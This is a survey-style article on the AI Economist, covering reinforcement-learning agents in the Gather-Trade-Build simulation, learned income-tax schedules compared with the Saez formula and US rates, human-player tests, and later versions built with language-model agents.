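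The buyer earns 22 coins per house and keeps 14 after paying 8 for the materials. Its labour is about 2.4, which covers two bids, one step to a free square and the building. That is 5.8 coins per unit of labour, compared with 5.2 if it had gathered everything itself. It also takes four steps per house instead of nine, which matters because the agent has only a thousand steps and can always use more coins. The prices are invented, but buying would still be better over a range of prices.

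Specialisation also raises productivity, since more of the materials go to the agent that gets the most coins for them. But incomes remain unequal, because sellers can get at most 10 coins for a unit and the builder keeps the rest of the payment for the house. In every setting Zheng and colleagues tested, the free market had the highest productivity and the lowest equality of the tax systems they compared.

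The direction of that result is unsurprising, given the conflict between equality and the incentive to work. The simulation is more useful for measuring the size of the trade-off, which is hard to work out on paper when agents can also change jobs, trade less or raise their prices.

### How much of this is emergent?

Zheng and colleagues present specialisation as emergent, meaning that the agents learned it rather than being programmed to do it. They contrast this with older economic simulations, in which researchers wrote the agents' rules of behaviour. The claim is fair in that no rule in the code makes an agent with low building skill sell its wood, but the designers did a great deal to make selling the best option for such an agent.

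Zheng and colleagues largely built the income inequality into the game. They drew the building skills from a Pareto distribution, a standard model of high incomes in which a few people are far above the rest. They then roughly adjusted the skills and labour costs so that agents would have to think strategically about how to earn a living, and so that the trained agents' incomes would resemble the US income distribution in 2018. Because of this tuning, the game can't be evidence that markets produce American levels of inequality. Zheng and colleagues don't use it that way, and they say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

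The journal version goes too far, however, in calling specialisation "entirely due to heterogeneity in skill". On the Open-Quadrant map, the least skilled agents start next to the wood or the stone, and the most skilled start where there is nothing to gather. An agent that starts in an empty area would have a reason to buy materials even if its skill were only average. The 2020 preprint more carefully attributes the division of labour to both skill and starting place.

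That earlier version is also the better evidence that skill matters, because it assigned skills and starting locations at random and still produced the same pattern. Untaxed results varied between the later maps, which suggests that location matters too. Training agents with equal skills in different locations, and agents with different skills in similar locations, would separate the two causes.

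All the agents in Gather-Trade-Build share one neural network. They behave differently because the network receives each agent's own skill, possessions and surroundings as input. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because it makes training more efficient, and they note that a useful behaviour learned by one agent becomes available to the others.

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sharing a network makes trade much easier to learn. Separate learners have to discover trade together, because asking for coins in exchange for wood achieves nothing unless another agent happens to bid for wood. An agent that tries it alone learns that it's a waste of effort. With a shared network, once two copies trade successfully by accident, training makes trading more likely for every copy at once, so each immediately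 has more partners.

The market also makes the accident likely. Orders stay open for 50 steps and reach the whole map, so the two agents don't have to meet or act at the same time. If one agent bids for wood at a random price and another offers to sell it at a random price, the orders match in 66 of the 121 possible price combinations, or 55% of the time. The game also has a built-in currency that all agents want from the start.

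Johanson and colleagues built a game with less of this help. Each agent has its own network, produces fruit, and barters one kind for another with nearby agents. Agents that could only drop items or give them away didn't learn to trade, since there is no point in giving something away before the other side has learned to give something back. Agents did learn to trade when the game automatically swapped goods after two of them had made compatible offers. Separate learners can therefore discover trade without a shared network or a currency, but these still needed a built-in exchange mechanism. The agents in Gather-Trade-Build are better described as learning to use a market than as creating one.

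Ponse and colleagues tested whether sharing a network changes what agents learn to do. They trained agents in EconoJax, with taxes switched off, in three ways: with one network for all agents, with a separate network for each agent, and with separate policies but a shared network for estimating future rewards. They repeated this with 4 and with 12 types of material. The agents' returns and the spread of actions across agents were about the same in every case. Giving each agent its number, which should make it easier for a shared network to give agents different roles, made no difference either.

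This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that copies of a single network can't develop a real variety of roles. They apparently can, as long as each copy can see its own skills. It is weaker evidence on the point Johanson and colleagues raised, because they were mainly concerned with how agents discover trade, and this comparison looks at agents at the end of training. EconoJax also keeps the central market and removes the map, so separate learners have little trouble finding a trading partner. Ponse and colleagues say that future work needs a better measure of diversity.

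Other experiments, with 100 agents sharing one network, produced much the same specialisation as the original game. Some agents gathered and sold, some bought and built, and some only traded or did no work. Materials that fewer agents were good at gathering also fetched higher prices. The division of labour therefore doesn't depend on the map, or on having only four or ten agents.

They had less success with the original game. They trained four agents with the published code for a week and completed about 150 million of the billion steps in the full experiment. Training often ran out of memory at that point, before the results had settled, so the attempt neither confirms nor contradicts what Zheng and colleagues found.

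## The AI Economist: learning an income tax in Gather-Trade-Build

Zheng and colleagues developed the AI Economist to reduce the income inequality that arises in the game without taxes. The name refers to both the planner, a neural network that sets the tax rates, and the method of training it alongside the agents.

### How the tax works

At the start of each of the episode's ten tax years, the planner chooses a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the game collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

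Zheng and colleagues took the brackets from the US federal income tax for single people, with one coin standing for $1,000. (They date the schedule to 2018, but the cutoffs are those for 2019.)

| Income in the tax year, in coins | US federal marginal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% |
| 9.7 to 39.5 | 12% |
| 39.5 to 84.2 | 22% |
| 84.2 to 160.7 | 24% |
| 160.7 to 204.1 | 32% |
| 204.1 to 510.3 | 35% |
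| Above 510.3 | 37% |

The bracket cutoffs are fixed. For each of the seven brackets, the planner picks a rate between 0% and 100% in steps of 5%, which allows $21^7$, or about 1.8 billion, different schedules. The same schedule applies to every agent. The planner sees each agent's coins, materials and income from the previous year, as well as the state of the market, but not the agents' skills.

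Each rate applies only to income within its bracket. Suppose four agents earn 20, 30, 40 and 200 coins in a year under the US rates. They owe 2.2, 3.4, 4.7 and 45.3 coins, a total of 55.6, and each gets back 13.9. The poorest agent gains 11.7 coins overall and the richest loses 31.4.

An agent's income for the year is the change in its coins. The coins a builder spends on wood and stone therefore reduce its taxable income, and materials an agent has gathered but not yet sold or used don't count as income.

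### Two measures of welfare

The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, and Zheng and colleagues trained separate planners for two measures of it. One is equality multiplied by productivity. If $C_{(1)}$ is the number of coins the poorest agent has, $C_{(2)}$ the next poorest, and so on up to $C_{(N)}$, multiplying out the two formulas gives

$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\, C_{(k)}$$

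With four agents, an extra coin adds 2 to the total if it goes to the poorest agent, 1.33 if it goes to the second poorest, 0.67 if it goes to the second richest, and nothing if it goes to the richest. So the top builder's income adds to this planner's total only to the extent that it reaches the other agents through taxes and trade.

The other measure is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, $\sum_i \omega_i u_i$, where each weight $\omega_i$ is proportional to $1/C_i$. If one agent has 100 coins and another has 400, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Ignoring labour, welfare is then about 61. It would rise only to 64 if the richer agent doubled its coins, but to 90 if the two agents split the original 500 coins evenly. Zheng and colleagues call this measure utilitarian, although ordinary utilitarianism gives everyone's utility the same weight.

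### The Saez tax

The main competitor to the learned tax comes from economic theory. The economist Emmanuel Saez (2000), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, expressed the best tax rates in terms of things that economists can try to measure, such as the distribution of incomes. In the form that Zheng and colleagues use, the best marginal rate $\tau$ for people who earn $z$ depends on three quantities, each of which can vary with $z$:

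$$\tau = \frac{1 - G}{1 - G + \alpha e}$$

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas*, explain where this comes from. Imagine that a government raises the marginal rate by a small amount $\Delta\tau$, but only on income between $z$ and $z + \Delta z$. Let $F(z)$ be the share of people who earn less than $z$, and $f(z)$ the density of people who earn about $z$. The change has three effects:

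1. Everyone who earns more than this pays an extra $\Delta\tau\,\Delta z$, which raises $\Delta\tau\,\Delta z\,(1 - F(z))$ in revenue.
2. The same people are worse off. If society values a coin in their hands at $G(z)$, the loss is $G(z)$ times that revenue.
3. People who earn between $z$ and $z + \Delta z$ keep less of what they earn there, so they work less. This loses $\Delta\tau\,\Delta z\, f(z)\, z\, e(z)\,\tau/(1-\tau)$ in revenue.

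At the best rate, the gain exactly equals the two losses, and solving for $\tau$ gives the formula. Its three ingredients are:

- $G(z)$, the average value to society of an extra coin for people earning more than $z$, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. The less society values extra coins for the rich, the higher the tax.
- $\alpha(z) = z f(z)/(1 - F(z))$, which compares the people the higher rate discourages with the people who simply pay more. The tax should be low where many people earn about $z$ and few earn more.
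- $e(z)$, the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an extra coin rises by 1%.

If the tax rate goes from 20% to 28%, people keep 72% of an extra coin instead of 80%, a drop of a tenth. With an elasticity of 0.87 their income falls by about 9%, and with an elasticity of 3 it falls by about 27%.

The schedule also depends on the distribution of top incomes. Saez found that in US data the average wage above a high threshold was about twice the threshold, whether the threshold was $150,000 or $30 million. With a tail like this, $\alpha$ stays constant while $G$ falls, so the best rates rise with income. Gather-Trade-Build caps building skill at three times the minimum, which shortens the tail, and the Saez tax there is regressive, meaning that the marginal rate falls as income rises. In the extreme case, the optimal marginal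 rate for the highest earner is zero in theory. Saez dismissed this result as of no practical interest because it applies to only one taxpayer, but in a game with four agents one taxpayer is a quarter of the population.

To apply the formula, Zheng and colleagues collected the agents' recent incomes, made the social value of a coin proportional to 1/income, and used one elasticity for all incomes.

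The other two baselines, no tax and the US federal rates, are not meant to be optimal. In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues also tried sharing all income equally. This led to almost perfect equality but such low productivity that the economy scored much worse on welfare.

### Training the agents and the planner

The agents and the planner both learn with PPO, the same policy-gradient method that other researchers have used in Cleanup. The order in which things happen matters a great deal:

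1. The agents first learn to play without taxes for 50 million steps. Labour costs start low and gradually rise to their full level. (A table in the 2021 preprint gives 25 million steps for this phase.)
2. Taxes begin. At first no marginal rate can be higher than 10%, and this cap rises to 100% over 27 million steps.
3. Meanwhile, the planner chooses its rates almost at random. It gets a bonus for unpredictability, which starts out large and shrinks over 50 million steps. The agents can see the current rates, so they learn how to respond to many different schedules.
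4. About 30 million steps after taxes begin, the bonus is small enough for the planner to start improving welfare. The agents and the planner then learn together until this taxed phase has lasted a billion steps, or about ten million tax years.

The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the planner's policy, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi]$. For each bracket the planner has 22 options, the 21 rates and "no change", so the entropy ranges from zero, when it always picks the same option, to $\log 22$, or about 3.1, when it picks them all equally often.

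The planner changes the tax schedule before the agents have finished adapting to it. In each round of training, 30 copies of the game run for 200 steps. According to the settings in the 2021 preprint by Zheng and colleagues, the program then updates the agents' network 40 times and the planner's 4 times, with a learning rate three times as high for the agents. The more frequent updates and higher learning rate should help the agents keep up with the changing tax rates.

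### What goes wrong without this order

If high taxes take most of what little an inexperienced agent earns, it may learn to stand still, as it might if it faced the full labour costs from the start. It then gets no more evidence about building, so it may never find out that building has become worthwhile under a lower tax.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the planner failed to improve welfare if the randomness bonus shrank too quickly, partly because the agents' poor behaviour distorted its reward. For example, agents that haven't yet learned to respond to taxes may build as many houses at a tax rate of 90% as at 10%, so a 90% tax appears to increase equality without reducing production. By the time the agents learn to stop building, the planner has settled on a bad schedule.

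Even with all these precautions, welfare drops when taxes come in and swings widely before it settles.

Zheng and colleagues present this joint learning as an answer to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data may no longer hold when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. The simulated agents adapt to each new policy, so the method avoids this problem inside the game. Real people may not adapt in the same way, which Zheng and colleagues began to examine by testing a learned tax schedule on human players in a simplified game.

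### A test where theory has the answer

Before turning to Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues tested the planner in an economy that meets the assumptions of the Saez formula. It has 100 agents and lasts one step. The planner sets the rates, and each agent then chooses how many hours $l$ to work at an hourly wage $\nu$ that depends on its skill. The agents don't trade or affect each other's wages. An agent's utility is its income after tax and redistribution minus $0.0005\, l^{3.5}$, so its best choice is close to

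$$l = \left(\frac{(1-\tau)\,\nu}{0.00175}\right)^{0.4}$$

The exponent is the elasticity. If agents keep 1% more of each extra coin, they work and earn about 0.4% more, whatever their skill.

Over five runs, the planner learned almost the same schedule as the Saez tax, and welfare under the two didn't differ significantly. Both gave clearly higher welfare than the US rates or no tax. This is good evidence that the planner can find the best schedule in a simple economy, but we can infer little from it about how close the planner gets in Gather-Trade-Build, where the agents' choices affect each other and nobody knows the best schedule.

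### Results in Gather-Trade-Build

On the Open-Quadrant map, the learned tax beat the Saez tax on both measures of welfare:

| Gain over the Saez tax | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

These figures come from ten training runs per setting, each with a different random seed. Zheng and colleagues averaged welfare over the last 3,000 episodes of each run. They also ran the four Split-World maps five times each. Six settings, two measures and three baselines gave 36 comparisons. The learned tax scored higher in all of them, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in 35. The exception was the comparison with the US rates on equality times productivity, on the map where the two agents with middling skill start near the wood.

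The significance tests account for random variation between training runs, since the seeds vary but the skills and the type of map don't. They can't show how well the method would work in a different economy, such as one with a different spread of skills.

With four agents, the learned tax transferred 46% more coins from the top builder to the others than the baselines did, and equality was at least 9% higher. The two least skilled agents also earned 9% more from trade. In the 2020 preprint, the learned tax raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax, so the product of the two rose by about 31%.

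In the four-agent game, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on income from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510 coins, so the learned schedule is neither progressive nor regressive. Under this schedule, agents had yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins at least 64% more often than under the baselines, and incomes above 510 far less often.

Runs in the same setting arrived at similar schedules. Zheng and colleagues treated each schedule as a list of rates and measured the distance between lists. The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. If all seven rates differed by the same amount, that would be about 6 percentage points within a setting and 22 between settings. The odd shape is therefore not an accident of one run, although the same mistake could still affect all of them.

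### Tax gaming

A schedule with a hump in the middle gives agents a reason to earn their income unevenly. Suppose the rate is 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 20% everywhere else. (These rates are only illustrative.) An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years owes, for each year,

$$0.2 \times 39 + 0.6 \times 121 = 80.4$$

or 160.8 coins in total. If it earns 320 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it owes

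$$0.2 \times 39 + 0.6 \times 121 + 0.2 \times 160 = 112.4$$

The agent has the same income over the two years but saves 48.4 coins, because it passes through the 60% range only once.

An agent can do this by stockpiling materials in one year and building with them in the next. Zheng and colleagues call it tax gaming, as distinct from tax evasion, which means hiding income and is impossible in the game.

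High earners learned to alternate between high and low incomes under both the learned tax and the Saez tax. To measure this gaming, Zheng and colleagues compared the tax an agent paid with what it would have paid if it had earned its average income every year. The learned tax lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still raised more than any of the other taxes.

The AI Economist reports no gaming under the US federal rates. Its measure, the tax saved through uneven incomes, could not have shown any, because uneven incomes never save tax when the marginal rate always rises with income. Earning 160 coins in each of two years costs 65.1 coins in total US tax, while earning 320 in one year and nothing in the other costs 87.2. The savings under the other taxes are also weaker evidence of strategy than they seem, since even random ups and downs in income tend to lower the total tax under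 a regressive schedule. Showing that the same agents have steadier incomes under the US rates would be more convincing.

### Why the Saez tax falls short

Zheng and colleagues measured the elasticity in the game by training agents under a range of flat taxes and recording the total income at each rate. The results gave a value of about 0.87. They then tried many values in the Saez formula and found that welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3.

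With $G = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, which are invented but plausible values, the formula gives a rate of 35% if the elasticity is 0.87 but only 13% if it is 3. For comparison, Gruber and Saez estimated an elasticity of 0.57 for US taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 and less than a third of that for everyone else.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to trade. The two least skilled agents never earn enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins, but their incomes fall when that rate goes up. The top builder responds to the higher rate by building less, so it buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales drop, and the gatherers lose income. In the derivation of the Saez formula, a higher rate on one range of income changes the behaviour only of people who earn in that range. The formula therefore leaves out the gatherers' losses. An exaggerated elasticity partly compensates for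 this by lowering the rates.

The effect on gatherers is clear in the data, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap it explains. The coins that agents pay each other cancel out in the group's total income, so the measured 0.87 already includes any drop in building caused by disrupted trade, but it doesn't show which agents bear the loss.

Differences between agents could also explain part of the gap. In the stopping-point calculation described earlier, a 50% tax cuts an agent's pre-tax earnings to about a tenth, which corresponds to an elasticity of around 3.3. But the calculation applies only to agents with time to spare. A top builder that uses every step of the episode may hardly respond to the tax, and it earns much of the total income. Zheng and colleagues report that the elasticity doesn't vary much with income, but they also found it too hard to measure reliably at separate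 income levels. Repeating both measurements with the market switched off would show how much of the gap is due to trade.

The 2020 preprint describes another way in which the Saez tax harms trade. Under this tax, the gatherers collected less, and the top builder spent more time gathering for itself. The definition of income may explain this. A sale adds to the gatherer's taxable income and reduces the builder's by the same amount. If the gatherer's marginal rate is 40% and the builder's is 20%, a sale for 5 coins costs the gatherer 2 coins in tax and saves the builder only 1. A regressive tax is therefore partly a tax on trade between poor and rich agents. The learned schedule's low rates between 9 and 39 coins may reduce this effect, if gatherers' incomes usually fall in that range.

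### How strong is the baseline?

In one respect, Zheng and colleagues were generous to the Saez tax. The 2020 preprint used an elasticity estimated from the agents' incomes and reported a gain of 16% in equality times productivity. In the later versions, they searched for the elasticity that gave the best welfare in each setting, which a real government couldn't do, and the gain was 12%. (They also changed other parts of the experiment, so the better baseline may not account for the whole difference.)

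But the Saez formula was still at a disadvantage, because its social weights match the utility measure only roughly and equality times productivity poorly, since the latter gives no weight to the richest agent's coins. This may be why the US rates, which nobody had adjusted to the game, often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The learned tax may therefore beat the best baseline by less than it beats the Saez tax.

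Economic theory also has better formulas than this one, including some that account for interactions between people. Zheng and colleagues write that traditional methods largely fail to account for such interactions, but *Nonlinear Taxation and International Mobility in General Equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea that taxes on skilled workers affect other people's wages to the economist Joseph Stiglitz in 1982. In *Nonlinear Tax Incidence and Optimal Taxation in General Equilibrium*, Sachs, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2020) derived tax formulas that include these effects. They found that when an existing tax system is progressive but not optimal, the effects can strengthen the case for higher taxes on the rich. Their formulas would need adapting to a game with a market for wood and stone.

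It would also have been useful to make a simpler comparison, with the best fixed set of seven rates found by direct search, to show how much the planner's yearly adjustments add. The planner can set seven rates every year in response to the economy, while the researchers could adjust only one number in the Saez formula. Some of the planner's advantage may come from this freedom rather than from accounting better for trade. Such checks are worthwhile because a planner that other researchers later trained failed to beat even the US federal schedule.

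### Schedules that nobody can explain

Zheng and colleagues say that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the learned schedules. On the Split-World maps, a planner that maximised equality times productivity taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84 coins when the two best builders started near the wood, and at higher rates when they didn't. They take such differences as a sign that the method adapts to its surroundings. That's a reasonable reading, given how well the schedules score, but without an explanation it is hard to tell which features of a schedule matter.

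This would be a serious problem for a real tax, which voters and legislators need to understand. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that simpler taxes may reduce welfare somewhat. In the 2020 preprint, they also decline to endorse using the schedule they found in the real economy.

The game also leaves out many of the ways people respond to taxes. The top builder can work less or move its income to another year, but it can't hide its coins or leave the country. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the taxes depends on leaving out such responses and on the chosen measure of welfare.

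## Gather-Trade-Build with human players and with language models

Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people. In 2020 they recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. About 300 people qualified by practising the game with no information about taxes. Players were put into groups of four, and each group played four games, one under each tax system: no tax, the US federal rates, the Saez tax and the learned tax. The researchers randomized the order because people get better at the game as they play.

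Each player got $5 for the series plus a bonus of 6 cents per point of utility, capped at $10. Utility again rose with coins after tax and fell with labour, so building a house for too little reward reduced a player's pay. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

### A simpler game for people

People need time to read the map and press a key, so the researchers slowed the game down and removed parts of it.

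| | Trained agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Market for wood and stone | Yes | No |
| Actions that count as labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only, at a 50% higher labour cost |
| Length of a game | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps in five minutes |
| Length of a tax year | 100 steps | 300 steps, or 30 seconds |
| Learned tax | A planner that can change the rates every year | One fixed schedule |

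The market went because the researchers tried several trading screens and found none that were usable enough.

The screen also showed how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax year, which made the results less variable. A tax reduces production when people decide that another house isn't worth the effort, and here the game calculated that point for them. The exit survey asked players whether they had built more houses than the game recommended. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a tax that they have to judge for themselves.

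### Carrying the schedule over

The researchers chose the learned schedule from several that had done at least as well as the other taxes among trained agents. They called it "Camelback" after its shape. Its rates on income between 39 and 160 coins were higher than those of the other taxes. People earned less than the agents, and few would have reached the upper brackets, so the researchers divided the bracket cutoffs by three, which moved the high rates to incomes between about 13 and 53 coins.

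Zheng and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, meaning that they didn't retrain the tax for people, though they did adjust it slightly by changing the cutoffs. They also seem to have tried other schedules on people before choosing this one, since they mention in a footnote that schedules from more random planners had transferred less well.

The Saez rates, like the learned tax, were tuned to the trained agents' economy. A government using the Saez formula would measure how its own population responds to taxes. The experiment is therefore a weaker test than comparing the learned tax with a Saez tax fitted to the human players.

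### What the human games found

The first batch had 58 people in 57 games, and the second had 57 people in 68 games. The researchers left out 14 of the 125 games because the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or idle players.

In the first batch, the learned tax did significantly better than no tax on equality times productivity, and about as well as the Saez tax. According to the main text, it also did better than the US rates, but in the caption to the results the two are described as competitive, and only the gain over no tax is reported as significant. In the second batch, the measure was an average of utilities that gives poorer players more weight, and the learned tax beat all three alternatives at the 5% level.

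The samples are small, with about 13 usable games per tax in the first batch and 15 in the second, and productivity varied widely between games. In the first batch, the significance test also counted each player as a separate observation, although all four players in a game share one value of equality times productivity, so the result looks more certain than it is. The second batch is sounder because the researchers kept the groups together and compared whole groups, but there were only about 17 groups. Leaving out games with low output could also make a tax that discourages work look better than it is, because more of its worst games would be excluded. Reporting both measures for both batches would have shown whether the results repeat.

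### People who block the way

People often reached lower utility than the trained agents, partly because some players blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The trained agents didn't learn to do this. Their game had a market, which the human version lacked, so an agent that blocked a gatherer would also lose a supplier. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference.

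In the preprint, the ranking of the taxes was roughly similar for people and agents, but people and agents behaved differently. The preprint therefore doesn't support an MIT Technology Review article, republished by Technology Times, which reported that the learned tax encouraged people to play in much the same way as the agents.

The missing market also makes it harder to explain why the learned tax did well. The researchers attribute the Saez tax's weakness among trained agents to the damage it does to trade. People couldn't trade, so the learned tax's lead over the Saez tax in the second batch must have another cause, perhaps larger transfers to the poorest players. The experiment suggests that a tax schedule learned in simulation can suit people in a similar but simpler game, but it can't confirm the researchers' explanation for the schedule's success among agents.

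### Votes on how to spend the revenue

Later researchers have changed what the government in the game does. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) uses six agents and three materials, any two of which make a house. Instead of going back to the agents in equal shares, tax revenue pays for changes in how fast the materials appear. The planner sets the tax rates under all three "governing systems", but the spending decisions differ:

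- Under the Full-Libertarian system, each agent ranks the materials and directs its own taxes accordingly.
- Under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system, the planner combines the agents' rankings and invests all the revenue to match.
- Under the Full-Utilitarian system, the planner ranks the materials itself and the agents have no vote.

The planner combines votes with a Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With three materials, a first place can earn two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three agents rank the materials wood, stone, iron; two rank them stone, iron, wood; and one ranks them iron, stone, wood. Stone gets 8 points, wood 6 and iron 4, so stone wins even though half the agents put wood first. Dizaji also tried counting only the votes of a random half of the agents ("Arbitrary") or of the richest half ("Extractive").

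Agents in this version can also trade finished houses, and unskilled agents can buy building skill from skilled ones. Agents built the most houses relative to these trades under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system, and within that system when everyone's vote counted. But productivity, equality and Dizaji's measure of how the poorest agent fares were all highest under the Full-Utilitarian system. Dizaji found higher prosperity under the libertarian system in an earlier version from 2023. The rules changed between versions, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they give little reason to expect either to hold in general.

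### Teachers and a shared language

In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, Dizaji (2024) gives the agents different letters for the same four materials. Two agents can build a house together only if they use the same letters for the materials it needs. If they don't, the program corrects one letter and gives both agents a small reward. In a second version, only the three teachers know which materials go together, and only the three students can build.

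The agents' letters converged fastest under the Full-Utilitarian system. Dizaji speculates that agents with no vote have a greater need for another way to coordinate. Letters between teachers and students converged completely under every system. In the version without teachers, they never converged completely, and no pair built a house together.

The abstract calls this strong evidence, but the paper's later description of its results as tentative is more accurate. The program makes the corrections, so the agents don't have to learn a language. The speed of convergence mainly shows how often they try to build together. Dizaji also ran each setting only once and averaged pairs of runs in which the planner had different goals. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 5 million steps, compared with 450 million in the 2020 preprint by Zheng and colleagues.

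### The same world with language models

Dizaji also rebuilt the house-building world in Concordia, a software library in which language models play characters and describe their actions in words. Another language model, the game master, determines what happens next. In this version, the game master also set the taxes, with either equality or productivity as the goal. Six characters, three skilled and three unskilled, played ten episodes under each combination of goal and governing system.

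When the game master aimed for equality, the characters seemed to build slightly more houses and trade more skill under the Full-Utilitarian system. When it aimed for productivity, they built and traded most under the Full-Libertarian system. Neither result matches the reinforcement learners, which built most relative to trading when the planner combined their votes. But the measure for the reinforcement learners is a ratio and the measure for the characters is a count, and each setting again had a single run, so there is too little evidence to show that the two kinds of agent respond differently to institutions.

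### A tax for a hundred language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tax planner but drops the map, the houses and the market. Its 100 workers all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and each has its own short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chooses only how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. Its income is those hours multiplied by a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data.

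The planner runs on the same model. Once per tax year, it can move the rate in each bracket up or down by as much as 20 percentage points, and the workers share the revenue equally. The models learn from their prompts, which include past results such as the best tax schedule so far and the welfare it produced. Their weights never change.

As in the original game, the planner does badly if the workers have no time to adapt. It reached 62% of the estimated best welfare with a tax year of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps, and 90% with 128 steps. Longer years brought no further improvement. The prompt also affected the results. In one comparison, removing the instruction to settle on a good schedule cut the result from 85% to 63%, while removing the instruction to explore cut it to 78%.

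In the main test, with seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US federal rates, while a search that made small changes to that schedule and kept the best one raised it by 114%. In a second test, with three brackets, a schedule from the Saez formula also beat the planner. This contradicts the abstract, which says that the planner improves on Saez solutions. Both rival schedules started from the planner's solution, so the model seems useful for finding a good schedule that a conventional method can then improve.

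A gain of 93% is very large for a change in tax rates, and much of it may come from how the main test defines utility. A language model judges whether each worker would be satisfied with its taxes, given its biography. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a mismatch in one bracket halves a worker's utility. Removing the mismatch therefore doubles the worker's utility, even if its hours and income stay the same. This makes the result depend heavily on a language model's predictions of how an entrepreneur or a teacher would feel about a tax.

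The welfare measure has a flaw of its own. If $u_i$ is a worker's utility and $z_i$ its income before tax, welfare is

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

A worker with a utility of 300 and an income of 60 adds 5 to total welfare. If its income falls to 30 and its utility to 200, it adds 6.7, so welfare rises although the worker is worse off. Zheng and colleagues largely avoid this problem by scaling the weights so that they always sum to one. It may have had little effect here, because Karten and colleagues report that the pre-tax income distribution stayed stable.

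They also let workers elect the planner each year from candidates who wrote campaign platforms. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. In a group of 100, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new tax schedule.

### Is the economy realistic enough?

Economists first criticized Gather-Trade-Build for having too few agents. In the article that Technology Times republished, Blake LeBaron of Brandeis University liked the idea but didn't think that a few agents could give deep insights, and he wanted about 100. The developers agreed and were aiming for about 100 too, but their journal version used at most ten. Others have since built much larger simulations. EconoJax has run with 100 agents, and *TaxAI* (2023) can simulate up to 10,000.

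The missing parts of the economy are harder to add. *Can AI model economic choices?*, a report from the US think tank Brookings, lists employment, housing, education, finance and government among them, and predicts that a realistic version would take an enormous amount of time. David Parkes of Harvard, one of the developers, told MIT Technology Review that he expected the tool to reproduce existing theoretical results once they had added more agents and features such as companies, which would make it useful. Doyne Farmer, an economist at Oxford, was less convinced and expected this to take some time, because "the real world is way too complicated."

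Stephan Zheng pointed out in ZDNet's *Salesforce's AI Economist research wants to explore the equilibrium* that traditional economics also simplifies, for instance by assuming that the world stays much the same from year to year. His point is fair for economic theory, but less so for practical tax models. Brookings describes models with thousands of adjustable inputs that calculate the tax on real, anonymised returns. Their weakness is that they rely on past estimates of how people respond to tax changes, which are less reliable for large reforms. Brookings therefore finds the agents that learn to respond more promising than the planner.

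*TaxAI* criticises earlier simulators, including the AI Economist, for drawing only partly on economic theory and not using real data. Households in *TaxAI* work and save as they do in a standard economic model of how wealth is distributed. *EconGym* (2025) has 11 types of role, compared with two in the AI Economist.

The complaint about data is slightly too strong, since the developers tuned the game roughly to US incomes. But matching incomes isn't enough for a study of taxes, because two economies with the same incomes can respond very differently to a higher tax rate. *LLM Economist* has the same limitation. It fits workers' skills closely to census data but doesn't compare their responses to taxes with those of real taxpayers.

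Brookings also objects that the trained agents are "preternaturally rational", and cites the human players' lower scores as evidence. Language models with biographies might remedy this, because their decisions can reflect opinions and mistakes. However, they would have to make the same mistakes as people, and a biography doesn't guarantee that.

Richard Socher of the Salesforce team told MIT Technology Review that if an AI recommends a tax, "you'd better be able to say why." The team released its code so that others could examine it. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the team's follow-up, makes data and interpretability explicit goals but still describes the work as a proof of concept.

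Karten and colleagues argue that language models can match reinforcement learning while also giving reasons for their decisions, but the researchers didn't run a reinforcement-learning planner for comparison. Their planners do write out reasons. One candidate, for example, promised lower rates on middle incomes to win over company founders without losing the teachers' support. Such reasons are easier to read than a network's weights, but the researchers didn't test whether the stated reasons explain the rates the model chose.

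## Planners that learn to pay and tax, tried in both games

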